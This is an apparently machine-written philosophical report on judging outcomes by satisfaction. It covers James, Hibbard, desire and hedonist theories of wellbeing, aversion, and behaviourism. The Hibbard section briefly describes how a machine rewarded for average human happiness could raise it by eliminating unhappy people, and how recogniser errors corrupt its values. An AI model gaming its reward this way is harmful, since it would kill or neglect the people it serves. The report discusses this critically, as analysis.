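# Satisfaction and dissatisfaction as a moral measure of outcomes: whose signs of wellbeing a decision system should count

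## The idea of judging outcomes by satisfaction

An old family of ethical views, of which utilitarianism is the best known, ranks outcomes by how much they satisfy people and how little they dissatisfy them. Anyone who acts on such a view, whether a parent dividing a cake or a ministry dividing a budget, needs a measure of satisfaction and a way to apply it. A decision system is any person, institution or machine that chooses among outcomes by a stated measure.

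A decision system that judges outcomes by satisfaction faces a practical difficulty, because nobody can observe another person's satisfaction directly. The system has to rely on signs, which are observable things it takes to show satisfaction or dissatisfaction, such as a smile, a complaint or a pattern of brain activity. Suppose a walk-in clinic has one doctor on duty, and the nurse at the desk sends patients in according to how distressed they look. The clinic's stated aim is to relieve the worst distress first, but the nurse ranks patients by their faces and posture. On most mornings, ranking them by their actual distress may produce nearly the same queue. Much of the argument over satisfaction as a moral measure concerns the difference between satisfaction and its signs.

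### James's argument

William James gave the clearest early statement of the idea in *The Moral Philosopher and the Moral Life*, an address to the Yale Philosophical Club published in the *International Journal of Ethics* in April 1891. James, who taught physiology, psychology and philosophy at Harvard, wanted ethics to depend on experience, as physics does. He asked how a philosopher can rank the many things people want without promoting personal preferences.

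James begins by imagining a world that holds only physical and chemical facts, with no God and no spectator. He thinks no state of that world could be better than another, because nothing in it wants anything and "better" is not a physical relation. Once the world contains a single feeling being, good and bad can exist, since things can go well or badly for someone. If a second being with different likes is added, the two may want things that cannot both happen.

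James then turns to obligation, arguing that any demand, however slight and however weak the creature that makes it, gives others a reason to meet it. People usually suppose that a demand binds others only when something beyond it, such as a moral law, makes it valid, but James could find no such thing. Anyone who denies that a demand gives others a reason to meet it has to prove it, and the only proof James would accept is another creature with an opposing demand.

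James looked for what all the things people demand have in common. He considered answers that moral schools had proposed, among them the mean between two extremes, the will of God, the survival of the species and harming no one. Some do not fit every case and others are too vague to apply. The capacity to bring happiness did best, but people want many things without aiming at happiness, so a happiness test has to cover those as well. James argued that a test this broad amounts to the principle that the good consists in satisfying demand, whatever the demand is for.

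Nearly every good competes with some other good for the same time and space. People cannot spend their money and still grow rich, or take a holiday and get ahead with their work, so they must give up part of what they want, and the philosopher needs to know which part. James held that moralists should not settle this by taste. He concluded that the guiding principle must be to satisfy as many demands as possible at all times, and that the best act is the one "awakening the least sum of dissatisfactions".

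James treats the number of demands met, the sum of dissatisfactions and the number of ideals destroyed here as if they were one measure, but they can lead to different decisions. Suppose closing a noisy bar at midnight would mildly annoy two hundred drinkers but help three neighbours who have not slept properly in a month. A council that counted demands would keep the bar open, but one that summed dissatisfactions might well close it. James's remark that a desire binds others "to the extent of its amount" suggests that he meant the sum, with each desire weighted by its strength, though he never explained how to do the weighing.

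James's argument is weakest on obligation. Slater, in *Ethical Naturalism and Religious Ethics*, points out that James treats two statements as one: that there is no obligation without a claim, and that there is some obligation wherever there is a claim. A reader can accept the first without the second. If making a demand were enough to bind others, a blackmailer's demand would bind the victim, and most people think some claims have no moral force. The obvious fix is to say that a claim creates an obligation that weightier ones may override, and Lekan, in *Strenuous Moral Living*, reads James in roughly that way. Slater thinks this fix gives up too much of James's view, because claim and obligation then no longer "cover each other exactly", as James said they do.

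That consequence seems acceptable. The principle of choosing the least sum of dissatisfactions requires only that every demand count for something, so the blackmailer's demand can be counted and still be outweighed. Whether it should count at all is a harder question. James's challenge to "prove why not" shifts the burden of proof without giving a reason to count it, and his example of a lifeless world doesn't give one either. Even if nothing is good unless some feeling being exists, it doesn't follow that the good consists in giving such beings what they demand.

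Marchetti, in *William James on Truth and Invention in Morality*, denies that James meant to offer a moral theory. On this reading, the essay criticises the wish to have one, and philosophers such as Richard Gale, who found in it a duty to maximise the satisfaction of desire over its frustration, have mistaken its purpose. Much of the essay fits this reading. James preferred chaos to an order built on any single philosopher's rule, and he thought philosophers no better than anyone else at picking the best outcome in a real emergency. Still, he stated the principle explicitly and offered it as a guide. Others can use it as a measure whether or not James would have offered it as one.

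### Complaint as evidence

A principle about dissatisfaction is of little use without some way to detect it, and James proposed listening for complaints. In his account, slavery, polygamy, judicial torture and arbitrary royal power all gave way to "actually aroused complaints". He saw both the reformers of his own day, from socialists to anti-vivisectionists, and the conservatives who opposed them as running experiments in how to live. He judged each experiment by "how much more outcry or how much appeasement comes about". If a philosopher chooses badly, James wrote, "the cries of the wounded will soon inform him of the fact".

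This gives the essay a conservative lean. Existing laws and customs have been tested for a very long time, so James presumed that they yield the most satisfaction anyone has yet managed. He ranked them highest until some new order quiets the complaints they cause "without producing others louder still". A lack of complaints therefore counts in an arrangement's favour. That inference assumes that injured people complain and that somebody listens, and James's own examples cast doubt on it. He writes in one passage that the cries arrive "soon", but in another that slavery succumbed "slowly". He mentions the "unnamed and unnamable sorrows" that marriage brings to many, which by his own description had not yet been put into words. He also observes that when a society has sacrificed an ideal and the ideal's defenders come back to accuse it, everyone applauds the refusal to listen.

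At the end of the essay, James argued that a perfect ranking of demands would exist only in the thought of a divine thinker. Since nobody knows what that thinker thinks, people can only try out rankings and see who complains.

Lekan notes that the essay is unclear about whether a demand must be spoken. James's word "claim" suggests something that a person, or someone acting for them, puts into words. Elsewhere he writes of demands in a way that covers any desire, so that animals, small children and the insane also make claims, as far as others can understand them without speech. The choice matters a great deal for a decision system. If a demand is an act of speech, the complaint itself creates the obligation, and others owe nothing to a creature that stays silent. If a demand is a desire, the complaint is evidence of a desire that already existed. James's phrase about any creature, however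 weak, favours the second reading, as does the idea of a wound, since a creature can be wounded without crying out.

Observers can misread the signs of other people's wellbeing, and James knew how badly. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *William James* recounts a story from his later essay "On a Certain Blindness in Human Beings" (1899). Riding through the mountains of North Carolina, James saw treeless clearings with scarred earth and a few patches of corn, and thought the land was devastated. Then he talked to the settlers who had cut down the forest to make their farms, and came to see the clearings as they did, as a record of duty, struggle and success. The conversation corrected what he had taken the landscape to show about the people who lived there.

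### Hibbard's proposal

In *Super-intelligent Machines*, Bill Hibbard (2001) proposed building a concern for human happiness into machines far more intelligent than any person. He expected these machines to know billions of people well, whereas a human being can know about two hundred. Hibbard, who worked at the University of Wisconsin–Madison, published the piece as a column in *Computer Graphics*, condensing a book draft from the same year, *Götterdämmerung*. He does not mention James, whose essay appeared 110 years earlier.

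The science-fiction writer Isaac Asimov imagined robots governed by fixed laws, the first of which banned injuring human beings. In *Emotions Versus Laws as the Keys to the Ethical Design* (2002), Hibbard argued that laws would not work because every system of laws contains ambiguities and conflicts that only a judge can resolve. Letting the machines judge their own cases would leave no safeguard, and the complexity of the cases would overwhelm human judges. He turned instead to reinforcement learning, in which a machine comes to repeat behaviour that brings a reward and drop behaviour that brings a penalty, so whoever chooses the rewards shapes the machine's conduct.

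Hibbard's scheme starts with fairly simple machines that learn to recognise happiness and unhappiness in people's faces, voices and body language. Engineers then build what these machines learn into more complex machines as innate values. Such a machine receives a reward when people are happy and a penalty when they are unhappy. It also learns to predict future happiness, much as investors' learning programs predict share prices, and the predictions become part of the reward. In 2001 Hibbard added predicted health and wealth as possible rewards. In 2002 he described a simulator that would let the machine balance immediate gratification against people's best long-term happiness. The machine was to have no values in its own interest, except those it derives from serving people better, and Hibbard called this whole attitude love.

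The 2002 paper makes a political argument for judging outcomes by satisfaction. It argues that democracy relies on people to be the best judges of their own interests, and that a machine should likewise go by what makes them happy. The parallel is loose, because a voter considers a question and answers it, while someone whose face a machine reads has given no answer and may have no view on the choice the machine is about to make.

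Hibbard saw that if the reward is the average happiness of human beings, the machine can raise it by getting rid of the unhappy. If three people's happiness stands at 8, 8 and 2, the average is 6. If the third person dies, the average rises to 8, though nobody's life has improved. A one-slide outline of the scheme, *What is This Thing Called Love?*, puts "NOT" in capitals before "a single value for average human happiness". Hibbard replaced the average with the love of a mother who values each of her children and spends her energy where it is needed.

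The comparison rules out the murderous reading and suggests extra effort for whoever is worst off, but it is not yet a rule that a machine could follow. A mother with one free hour and two children who both need it loves them equally and still has to choose. Hibbard recognised that people's interests conflict, and he expected the machines to learn how to balance them from sane, well-meaning human teachers, which leaves a large part of the ethics to the teachers. Others have disputed whether such a machine would be safe, and *The Error in My 2001 VisFiles Column* (Hibbard, 2012) discusses a fault in his own first version.

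Hibbard's machines would have a very different role from James's philosopher. James wanted many experiments with nobody in charge, and he was alarmed by the idea of a single moralist with the power to decide which goods survive. Hibbard expected one or a few very large machine minds in close contact with everyone.

### Signs, states and three separate claims

The distinction between a sign and what it indicates is much older than either proposal. In *On Christian Doctrine*, Augustine contrasts signs that living beings give one another on purpose, to show what they feel or think, with natural signs, which indicate something without anyone intending it. Smoke is a natural sign of fire, and the face of an angry or sorrowful man is a natural sign of his feeling, whether he wills it or not. James's complaints are mostly signs that people give on purpose, while the expressions and postures in Hibbard's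 scheme are mostly natural signs. Both kinds of sign are evidence of a state, but the sign and the state can each occur without the other.

As a psychologist, James linked emotion and its bodily expression more closely than most people do. The *Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy* summarises his theory that the expression comes first: we feel sorry because we cry, and grief without tears, sobs or a pang in the breast would not be an emotion at all. But if crying causes sorrow, the two are still distinct, and an onlooker sees only the crying.

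James and Hibbard each combine three independent claims. The value claim is that satisfaction is what makes one outcome better than another. The evidence claim is that the signs a decision system can observe show how satisfied people are. The counting claim is that the system includes the signs of everyone concerned and gives each person's signs their proper weight. An objection to one claim may not affect the others, and people who argue about "measuring satisfaction" are often defending one claim against an attack on another.

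In the clinic, each claim can fail while the other two hold. Suppose the nurse judges every face correctly but can see only the front two rows, or lets one large, noisy family outweigh four people who came alone. The counting claim then fails, and the nurse can fix this by walking round the room and keeping a fair list. James tried to secure this claim by admitting every demand on equal terms, including the philosopher's own, though he also recoiled from a world that keeps millions happy by tormenting one lost soul. Hibbard tried to secure it by refusing to average satisfaction across people.

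Or suppose the nurse sees everybody, and a man in severe pain is sitting quietly with a newspaper. The evidence claim has failed, and a better list will not help him, so the nurse has to ask him how he feels or examine him. People have an advantage over Hibbard's machine here because they can ask whether an outcry shows what it seems to show, as James did with the settlers. In Hibbard's scheme, the recogniser's classification of a face or voice is itself the reward, so any mistake in the recogniser becomes a mistake in what the machine values.

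The value claim can fail even when the signs are perfect. A woman in the waiting room has a painless lump, feels well, and needs the doctor more than anyone else there. A nurse who could read minds but ranked patients by distress would still send her in last, because distress is the wrong thing to measure. Defenders of satisfaction may answer that she would be far more distressed in a year's time, or that she wants to be healthy and the lump stands in the way. These answers rest on different ideas of satisfaction. Hibbard wrote of happy people, while James wrote of satisfying demands, and someone's demand for a clean river is met once the river is clean, whatever that person feels. Slater also distinguishes, within James's principle, between satisfying people's desires and satisfying their ideals. A smoker may desire a cigarette but hold the ideal of being someone who has given up smoking,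 and the principle does not settle which should prevail.

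## What satisfaction and dissatisfaction are

The word "satisfaction" can mean at least four things: the fulfilment of a desire, pleasure at learning of it, a contented mood, and a judgement about one's life overall. Suppose a retired teacher wants her old school to stay open. The council votes to keep it open, which fulfils her desire before she knows about the vote. When a neighbour tells her, she is delighted. Later that evening she is quietly content. Then an interviewer rings to ask how satisfied she is with her life overall, from 0 to 10, and she answers five because her husband died in the spring.

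She had desire fulfilment from four o'clock, meaning that the world was as she wanted it to be, whether or not she knew it. Her delight at six was pleasure, which includes every kind of enjoyment. Her contentment at eight was felt satisfaction, the calmer pleasure of feeling content at a given moment. Her answer of five expressed middling life satisfaction. Full life satisfaction is a favourable overall judgement of how one's life is going.

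None of these definitions implies that satisfaction is good for anybody. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Happiness* (2011) separates happiness as a state of mind from wellbeing, or what is good in itself for a person. Two people can agree about how pleased Genghis Khan was with his conquests and still disagree about whether he had a good life. Philosophers have proposed desire fulfilment, pleasure and life satisfaction as rival accounts of wellbeing. Hedonists, who hold the pleasure account, count felt satisfaction as one pleasure among others.

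### Getting what one wants

The desire theory holds that it is good in itself for a person to get what they want and bad not to get it. Most of its defenders give stronger desires more weight, according to *Desire-Fulfillment Theory* by Chris Heathwood, a philosopher at the University of Colorado Boulder and one of those defenders.

The theory became well established among economists, who gradually came to define satisfaction by what had first been a sign of it. A. C. Pigou, writing in 1920, thought that welfare consisted of states of consciousness. He needed a practical way to measure those states, so he proposed measuring them in money, through people's desires and aversions. Later welfare economists dropped the states of consciousness and treated the satisfaction of preferences as welfare itself.

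The main argument for the theory is that a person's good has to engage that person. The philosopher Peter Railton called the alternative "an intolerably alienated conception of someone's good". It is hard to believe that anyone benefits from something they don't care about and never will. The theory can also explain why friendship and knowledge seem good for everyone, since nearly everyone wants them.

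People want things that harm them. Heathwood imagines longing for a slice of cherry pie without knowing that he has become allergic to cherries. Many desire theorists respond by counting only the desires a person would have if fully informed. James Griffin objected that he might want caviar if he were fully informed, but giving it to him now, when he has not acquired the taste, would not benefit him. Heathwood instead counts people's actual desires and says that eating the pie is good in itself but bad overall, because the resulting illness will frustrate many other desires.

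In *Reasons and Persons* (1984), Derek Parfit describes a case in which you meet a stranger who seems to have a fatal disease, and you strongly want the stranger to recover. The stranger does recover, but you never meet again or hear of it. Your desire has come true, so the standard desire theory implies that your life has gone better. Parfit found that implausible.

One reply is to count only desires about one's own life. But a football supporter can care about a victory as much as about anything personal, and the victory does seem to benefit the supporter. *Concurrent Awareness Desire Satisfactionism*, a recent defence of a revised desire theory, also challenges this reply, using the case of an author under a repressive government who has a friend smuggle his manuscript abroad. It appears there to great acclaim, but the news never reaches him. His desire was about his own life, yet he seems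 to gain no more from its coming true than Parfit's well-wisher, who also never learns the outcome.

That suggests counting a desire only when the person knows it has come true. Heathwood (2006), in *Desire Satisfactionism and Hedonism*, holds that a person benefits if they want something and believe they have it, even if the belief is false. The awareness paper objects that people could then improve their lives by fooling themselves, and it requires both that the desire has come true and that the person is aware of it. It also describes someone whose desires have all come true but who believes, on excellent but misleading evidence, that none has. Such a person would be miserable every day, and it would be very odd to call that life perfect.

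A requirement of this kind implies that nothing outside a person's awareness can benefit them, so presumably nothing outside it can harm them either. A husband's affair would then do his wife no harm if she never learned of it or felt its effects, but many people think it would harm her.

Fulfilling some desires seems worthless, even when the person knows they have been fulfilled. Parfit imagines giving you an addictive drug that brings neither pleasure nor pain. You wake every morning with a powerful desire for another injection, which is always available. You would have one more strong desire fulfilled each day, but few people would accept the offer. Heathwood (2019), in *Which Desires Are Relevant to Well-Being?*, answers that "want" has two senses. People want something in a behavioural sense if they are disposed to act to get it, and in a richer sense if it genuinely appeals to them.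 He argues that only wants in the richer sense bear on wellbeing.

His example of a smoker who gives up shows how much the two can differ. For a month the smoker craves cigarettes almost constantly, but at every moment he most wants not to smoke, and he doesn't. If wellbeing meant getting what he most wanted in the behavioural sense, the month would have been excellent, but he says he never wants to live through another like it. A decision system that infers people's wants from their choices will have trouble with this distinction, because an addict's purchases look the same as an enthusiast's in a shop's records.

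### Pleasure

Hedonists, of whom Jeremy Bentham and John Stuart Mill are the best known, hold that wellbeing consists in a favourable balance of pleasure over pain. The view's main strength is that pain seems, without further explanation, bad for whoever feels it. In *Life satisfaction and its discontents*, Plant finds it odd to think that suffering is bad for people only because it makes them think less well of their lives. Hedonism also applies easily to babies and dogs.

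Pleasure is hard to define. A massage, a glass of wine and good news about a school have no obvious sensation in common. Someone who wants peace and quiet, and gets it, can thoroughly enjoy life without any pleasurable sensations. Many hedonists therefore treat pleasure as the attitude of being pleased that something is the case. On Heathwood's analysis, a person is pleased at a given time that something is so if and only if, at that time, they want it for its own sake and believe that it is so.

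He tests this on his own experiences. He once wanted a sugary breakfast cereal he had loved as a child, got it, and hated it, which seems to be a case of desire and belief without pleasure. He answers that the desire disappeared with the first mouthful. When his wife unexpectedly massaged his shoulders, he enjoyed something he had not been wanting, but he says he began to want it as soon as he felt it. If the analysis is right, pleasure is wanting something while believing that one has it, and the best version of hedonism is the same theory as the best version of the desire theory. The teacher was pleased at six because she had come to believe that the vote had already gone her way, and she would have been just as pleased if the neighbour had got it wrong.

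The standard objection to hedonism builds on that last point. In *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974), Robert Nozick imagined an experience machine that could give a person any experiences they liked. Someone inside might feel that they were writing a great novel or making close friends while doing neither. Hedonism implies that a lifetime in the machine, with experiences chosen for enjoyment, would be as good for a person as a life can be. Many people think such a life would not be good at all and conclude that hedonism is false.

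Heathwood accepts the implication. He thinks the deceived life is high in wellbeing, and that people rate it lower because it does badly on other scales, such as dignity or achievement. For those who can't accept this, he describes a version of hedonism in which pleasure counts for more when what pleases the person is real. His first reply is difficult to refute, but it leaves a problem for decision systems. If people care about achievement and honest dealing for their own sake, and these are not part of wellbeing, then a system that measures only wellbeing will neglect things they want it to protect.

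Pleasant moments can also hide a person's underlying condition. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes someone in deep distress who keeps so busy that most of her hours are pleasant, though she breaks down in tears whenever things go quiet. A hedonist may have to call her happy, but philosophers who identify happiness with a person's whole emotional condition, including moods below the surface, would not.

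### Judging one's own life

L. W. Sumner argues that wellbeing consists in being satisfied with one's life, provided the satisfaction is informed and autonomous. It is informed if it would survive learning the relevant facts, so a man who is content only because he does not know of his partner's infidelity is not doing well. It is autonomous if the judgement is the person's own and not the product of manipulation. The view is appealing because it gives each person authority over what makes their life good. A painter who is poor, rejected and often miserable may firmly judge that this life is better than life as an accountant would be. Hedonism implies that the painter is mistaken if accountancy would be more pleasant.

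The philosopher Dan Haybron doubts that these judgements are a reliable guide to how well someone's life is going. People have no settled way of adding up the many goods in a life, so someone could reasonably rate a mixed year a four or a seven. Satisfaction also involves deciding what is good enough, and people's values may not settle that. A cancer patient may be more satisfied with life after the diagnosis than before it, out of gratitude for what remains, while believing that things have got worse. By the same reasoning, people in a country may report high satisfaction only because they have low standards for what is good enough.

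Plant, a philosopher at the Happier Lives Institute, thinks neither doubt damages the theory. If individuals really are the authorities on their own lives, they may add up the parts however they choose. And the theory can be about how well a life is going instead of whether it is good enough. These replies do more to defend the theory than to help anyone use it, because if the same person could equally well have answered four or seven, a ministry that allocates money based on that answer is relying on something close to chance.

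Plant also claims that life satisfaction theories are a kind of desire theory. Parfit had distinguished desires for particular things from global desires, which concern one's life as a whole or a large part of it. His reason was that an addict can get the drug he wants every morning without wanting to live an addict's life. A global desire theory counts only how far a life matches the person's global desires. Plant asks how anyone could judge their life overall except by comparing how it is going with how they want it to go. If there is no other way, life satisfaction theories and global desire theories measure the same thing.

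Haybron put the difference crudely: desire satisfaction involves getting what you want, and life satisfaction involves thinking you are getting it. Plant replies that either theory can take either form, since Heathwood's desire theory requires only that you believe you are getting what you want, and Sumner's life satisfaction theory requires you to be right about the facts. That seems correct, but the cancer patient is still a problem for Plant. She wanted a long and healthy life and is not getting one, yet she affirms her life. Perhaps gratitude has changed what she wants. If it hasn't, she has judged her life by something other than her desires about it, and the two theories give different results in her case.

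Plant then argues that both are false. If a life goes well because the person judges that it does, anyone can have a perfect life by deciding to judge it perfect. Sumner's conditions don't prevent this, because an informed and unmanipulated person could still base the judgment on any reason, even that Paris is the capital of France. A defender might answer that people can't find their lives satisfying at will, any more than they can believe at will that it is raining. Even so, it seems backwards to say that a life goes well because the person judges that it does. Plant's other objection is harder to answer. A dog can't assess its life as a whole, so these theories imply that it has no wellbeing and that setting it on fire would not make it worse off.

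### Socrates and the fool

Mill saw that his hedonism seemed to favour easily contented people, and he tried to avoid that result. In *Utilitarianism* (1863) he wrote that it is "better to be Socrates dissatisfied than a fool satisfied". He distinguished happiness from contentment and argued that pleasures differ in quality as well as amount. He proposed judging which of two pleasures is better by asking people who know both. He thought they prefer a life that uses their higher faculties, even though it brings more discontent, and that the fool disagrees only because he knows one side of the question.

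The table sets this case beside the others, taking each sense of satisfaction in its plain form.

| Case | Desire fulfilment | Felt satisfaction | Pleasure | Life satisfaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The stranger recovers and you never hear of it | Rises | No change | No change | No change |
| A lifetime in the experience machine | Low, if you want real friends and achievements | High | High | High, but fails Sumner's information condition |
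| Socrates dissatisfied, compared with a satisfied fool | Probably higher for the fool, who wants little and gets it | Higher for the fool | Higher for the fool in amount, for Socrates in Mill's ranking of quality | Higher for the fool, unless Socrates approves of his life as a whole |
| The struggling painter, compared with the same person as an accountant | Higher for the painter, if desires about one's whole life decide | Lower for the painter | Lower for the painter | Higher for the painter |

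Mill's test is open to doubt. Socrates has presumably enjoyed idle pleasures, but he has never known what it is like to want nothing beyond them. The test also relies on what well-informed people prefer, so it has the same problem as Griffin's caviar example. Even if Socrates's life is better for Socrates, the fool might get nothing out of it.

Heathwood's treatment of the experience machine suggests another reading, in which people admire Socrates more but don't think he is better off. That may explain some of the case's force but probably not all of it, since parents choosing purely for a child's own sake would hesitate to choose the fool's contentment. The fool is also more realistic than he seems, because people can come to want only what they can get. A decision system that ranked outcomes by felt satisfaction would rank the fool above Socrates, so anyone who agrees with Mill has a reason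 to reject that measure, even if its signs of satisfaction are accurate.

### Whether dissatisfaction is only a lack of satisfaction

*Attraction, Aversion, and Asymmetrical Desires* (Pallies 2022) gives reasons to think that dissatisfaction isn't just the low end of satisfaction. If so, satisfying demands and avoiding dissatisfaction may be separate aims, though James treated them as one.

Daniel Pallies strongly wants not to be covered in ants. If someone tipped a bucket of ants over him, he would be much worse off than a person who did not mind them, but on an ordinary day without ants he is hardly better off than that person. The reverse is true of his desire to appear on television. An interview would delight him, but a day without one is hardly worse for him than for someone who never cared about television.

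He puts rough numbers on the two desires, counting the position of a person who doesn't care as zero. The ants desire is worth +1 when the world matches it and −5 when it does not, and the television desire is worth +5 and −1. The usual desire theory makes both the gain and the loss proportional to the strength of the desire. If a desire of strength *s* adds *a* × *s* to wellbeing when it comes true and subtracts *b* × *s* when it doesn't, then the gain divided by the loss is *a*/*b* for every desire. But that ratio is one fifth for the ants desire and five for the television desire, so no single *a* and *b* fit both. The same problem arises with any two desires if one has a larger gain than loss and the other has a larger loss than gain.

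Pallies concludes that desire is not a single attitude. Most desires mix attraction, as in looking forward to something, with aversion, as in dreading something. Getting what attracts us is good and getting what we are averse to is bad, but merely missing out on what attracts us isn't bad, and merely avoiding what we are averse to isn't good. If avoidance were good, people could improve their lives by learning to dread remote disasters that never happen.

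Kagan has objected that if attraction and aversion are separate attitudes, a person could have both towards the same feature of a thing, which would then be good and bad for them at once. Pallies doesn't find this troubling. He imagines a long car journey with an old school friend he no longer has much to say to, and thinks the trip could well be both good and bad for him.

Heathwood (2022), in *Ill-Being for Desire Satisfactionists*, reaches a similar conclusion more cautiously. Kagan had argued that failing to get what one wants is only the absence of a good. Heathwood compares two people on a cloudy day, one who wants sunshine and one who doesn't care. As far as the weather goes, the second person is neither well nor badly off. The first seems worse off than that, so something in the first person's situation appears to be positively bad. It could be the unfulfilled desire for sun or a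 dislike of the clouds.

Heathwood imagines a very simple creature that can taste something and dislike it but can't form the thought of not tasting it. The creature is averse to the taste without desiring its absence, so aversion can't just be a desire that something not be so. The experience is also plainly bad for the creature, although none of its desires is frustrated.

That leaves the possibility that frustrated desires are bad as well. Suppose you are on a train and hear a rumour of free beer. You hope it is true but wouldn't mind if it were false, and it turns out to be false. Heathwood's first impression is that you are slightly worse off than a passenger who never wanted any beer. But he also dislikes feeling the label in his shirt collar, and when he doesn't feel it, his dislike makes him no better off than someone who wouldn't notice it. If avoiding something you are averse to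 is not good for you, he reasons, then failing to get something you are attracted to is probably not bad for you. He tentatively concludes that the only thing bad for you is getting what you are averse to, and says that reasonable people can disagree.

On this view, a decision system may have to choose between giving satisfaction and relieving dissatisfaction. For example, a council with money for one project might spend it on a firework display that residents would love or on removing a smell they hate. If nobody minds going without fireworks, the display would relieve no dissatisfaction, however much satisfaction it brought.

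People's choices may not reveal whether they come from desire or aversion. Heathwood points out that if wanting something just means being disposed to bring it about, aversion is no different from desire, because a disposition to stop a smell is a disposition to produce its absence. Pallies notes that someone might make the same payment for clear skies out of delight in sunshine or out of dread of clouds.

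Psychologists also disagree about how to measure satisfaction and dissatisfaction. Souders and Yu (2025), in *Beyond the bipolar*, argue that the two can coexist and often need separate scales. A customer whose excellent dinner arrives 45 minutes late might rate their satisfaction with the food 9 out of 10 and their dissatisfaction with the timing 8 out of 10. On a single scale from very dissatisfied to very satisfied, their answer would land near the middle and look the same as that of a customer who felt little either way.

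The example is not decisive, because two ordinary scales, one for the food and one for the timing, would record the customer's opinion. Stronger evidence would show that satisfaction and dissatisfaction respond to different causes or change independently. Souders and Yu collect studies of that sort. In the 1950s Frederick Herzberg and colleagues interviewed engineers and accountants and concluded that poor pay and insecurity made people dissatisfied with their jobs, while recognition and responsibility made them satisfied. Research on income has found that more money reduces dissatisfaction with life but does little to produce high satisfaction. A six-month study of 351 students found that changes in wellbeing and changes in distress were only weakly related.

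Souders and Yu also ran a test on answers from 214 technology users, with mixed results. Satisfaction and dissatisfaction were moderately opposed, with a correlation of −0.48. Two separate scores explained 5 percentage points more of the variation in people's intention to keep using a product than a combined score did. But a statistical model with one underlying factor fitted the answers better than a model with two. That comparison is weak evidence because the reported figures indicate that the two models covered different questions. If they had covered the same ones, adding a second factor couldn't have worsened the raw fit.

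Other psychologists, including Zhao and Tay, defend a single continuum and argue that it allows people to report moderate amounts of both. Souders and Yu accept that one scale is enough when attitudes are stable and clearly positive or negative, or when a researcher needs only an overall judgment. Much of the evidence for separate scales concerns products and jobs, but some concerns life as a whole. Besides the research on income, Souders and Yu cite a survey study by Davern and Cummins (2006), which found that different variables influence satisfaction and dissatisfaction with life. This evidence gives a decision system good reason to ask about dissatisfaction separately when people are likely to have mixed feelings.

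### The signs each sense calls for

A decision system that aims at desire fulfilment has to find out what people want and then check whether they got it. The council needs the teacher's letter or vote to learn that she wants the school kept open. It should then check whether the school is open, which her face can't show. Purchases and other choices are useful signs of desire, but they need checking against what people say appeals to them, because an addict or a smoker may buy things that don't appeal to them.

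Felt satisfaction comes and goes, so its signs have to be recorded close to the moment. Possible signs include facial expressions, tone of voice, brain activity and self-reports made at the time. Researchers can also ask people to divide the previous day into episodes and rate each one, which takes around 40 minutes, according to Plant. The same signs can indicate pleasure in general. If pleasure is an attitude, a smile might show that the teacher is pleased, but someone would still have to ask her what she is pleased about and whether it is true.

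Life satisfaction is a judgement, so the obvious way to learn it is to ask. The usual question takes 30 seconds or less, and Plant thinks the answers may be useful evidence of wellbeing even if wellbeing doesn't consist in life satisfaction. Sumner's version would also require checking what the person knows and who has influenced them. Babies and dogs don't make this kind of judgement about their lives.

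Dissatisfaction needs its own signs, such as complaints, flinching, or answers to a direct question about what people would be glad to be rid of. James's cries of the wounded are signs of this kind. They are evidence of what people can't bear, but very little evidence of what would delight them.

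## Whether satisfaction can be defined by outward signs

So far, this report has treated outward signs as evidence of satisfaction. Some twentieth-century philosophers went further and claimed that outward signs are part of what words for mental states mean. If they were right, a decision system that had recorded every smile, answer and complaint would have all the facts about how satisfied people are.

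Desire fulfilment cannot be defined by outward signs. The retired teacher's desire for her school to stay open is fulfilled only if it stays open, however she behaves. Felt satisfaction, pleasure and life satisfaction are better candidates because they are states of a person. Most of the argument has used pain as its example, but much of it applies to these states too.

### Learning what "pain" and "content" mean

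A parent can teach a child the word "red" by pointing to a red cup, but cannot show the child a sample of pain. Children learn the word "hurt" when they fall over and cry, and an adult says that it must hurt. They learn "happy" and "content" in much the same way, from laughter, relaxed bodies and requests for a second helping. If these words named something wholly private, it is hard to see how an adult could correct a child who misused them, or how two people could find out that they meant the same thing. Ludwig Wittgenstein wrote in *Philosophical Investigations* (1953) that an inner process needs outward criteria.

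Logical behaviourists held that a statement about someone's mind means the same as a statement about how that person tends to behave. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Functionalism* (2004), "Henry has a toothache" means roughly that Henry is disposed, all things being equal, to moan and rub his jaw. A disposition is a tendency that a thing can have without showing it, as a glass is fragile even if nobody drops it.

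In *Brains and Behavior*, Hilary Putnam (1965) traces the idea of defining mental states by behaviour to a model in mathematics. Alfred North Whitehead and Bertrand Russell had identified the number two with the set of all two-membered sets, so that statements about numbers became statements about sets. Around 1930 a group of philosophers in Vienna proposed to translate statements about the mind into statements about behaviour in the same way. Nobody ever completed that translation, as the mathematicians had completed theirs.

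A public measure of satisfaction seems to need outward evidence more than private thinking does, but this doesn't require defining satisfaction by its outward signs. A ministry that refuses someone help owes that person a reason they can check. Without public evidence, an official could always claim to know that an applicant is happier than she says. But evidence of satisfaction can be public even if satisfaction itself is not, just as a jury can decide from a defendant's conduct whether he meant to kill without believing that the intention was the conduct.

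The theory also gives an odd account of how people know their own minds. *Some objections to behaviorism* (Speaks, 2006) quotes the philosopher Gilbert Ryle, who wrote that a bored man finds out he is bored partly by noticing that he glumly says so, but the teacher does not learn that she is content by hearing herself hum.

### Putnam's argument

By 1961, when Putnam first presented his paper, behaviourists had given up on fully translating statements about the mind into statements about behaviour. They still held that a statement about pain implies something about behaviour because of what "pain" means, perhaps qualified by "normally". Putnam set out to refute this weaker claim too.

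He imagined people who feel pain without behaving as if they do. An imaginary case can refute a claim about real people if the claim is a definition, because a definition has to hold in every possible case. "John is a bachelor" implies that John is unmarried, whoever John is. Smoke is good evidence of fire but does not imply it. If even one story of pain without its signs is coherent, then wincing is also only evidence of pain and not part of its definition.

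Putnam argues that "causes are not logical constructions out of their effects", and uses the names of diseases to illustrate this. Doctors once recognised polio by its symptoms. After the discovery that a virus caused it, they said that some patients with every symptom had turned out not to have polio. If "polio" had simply meant the symptoms, a doctor who suspected before the discovery that some of these patients didn't have polio would have been contradicting himself. Putnam thinks the word meant something closer to "the disease normally responsible for these symptoms". On that reading, people can use the symptoms to pick out the disease, but a patient can have the disease without the symptoms. Pain, likewise, is the feeling that people normally show by wincing or saying "ouch".

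This also answers the argument from learning. The child learns the word from the crying, but the word means whatever is making people cry.

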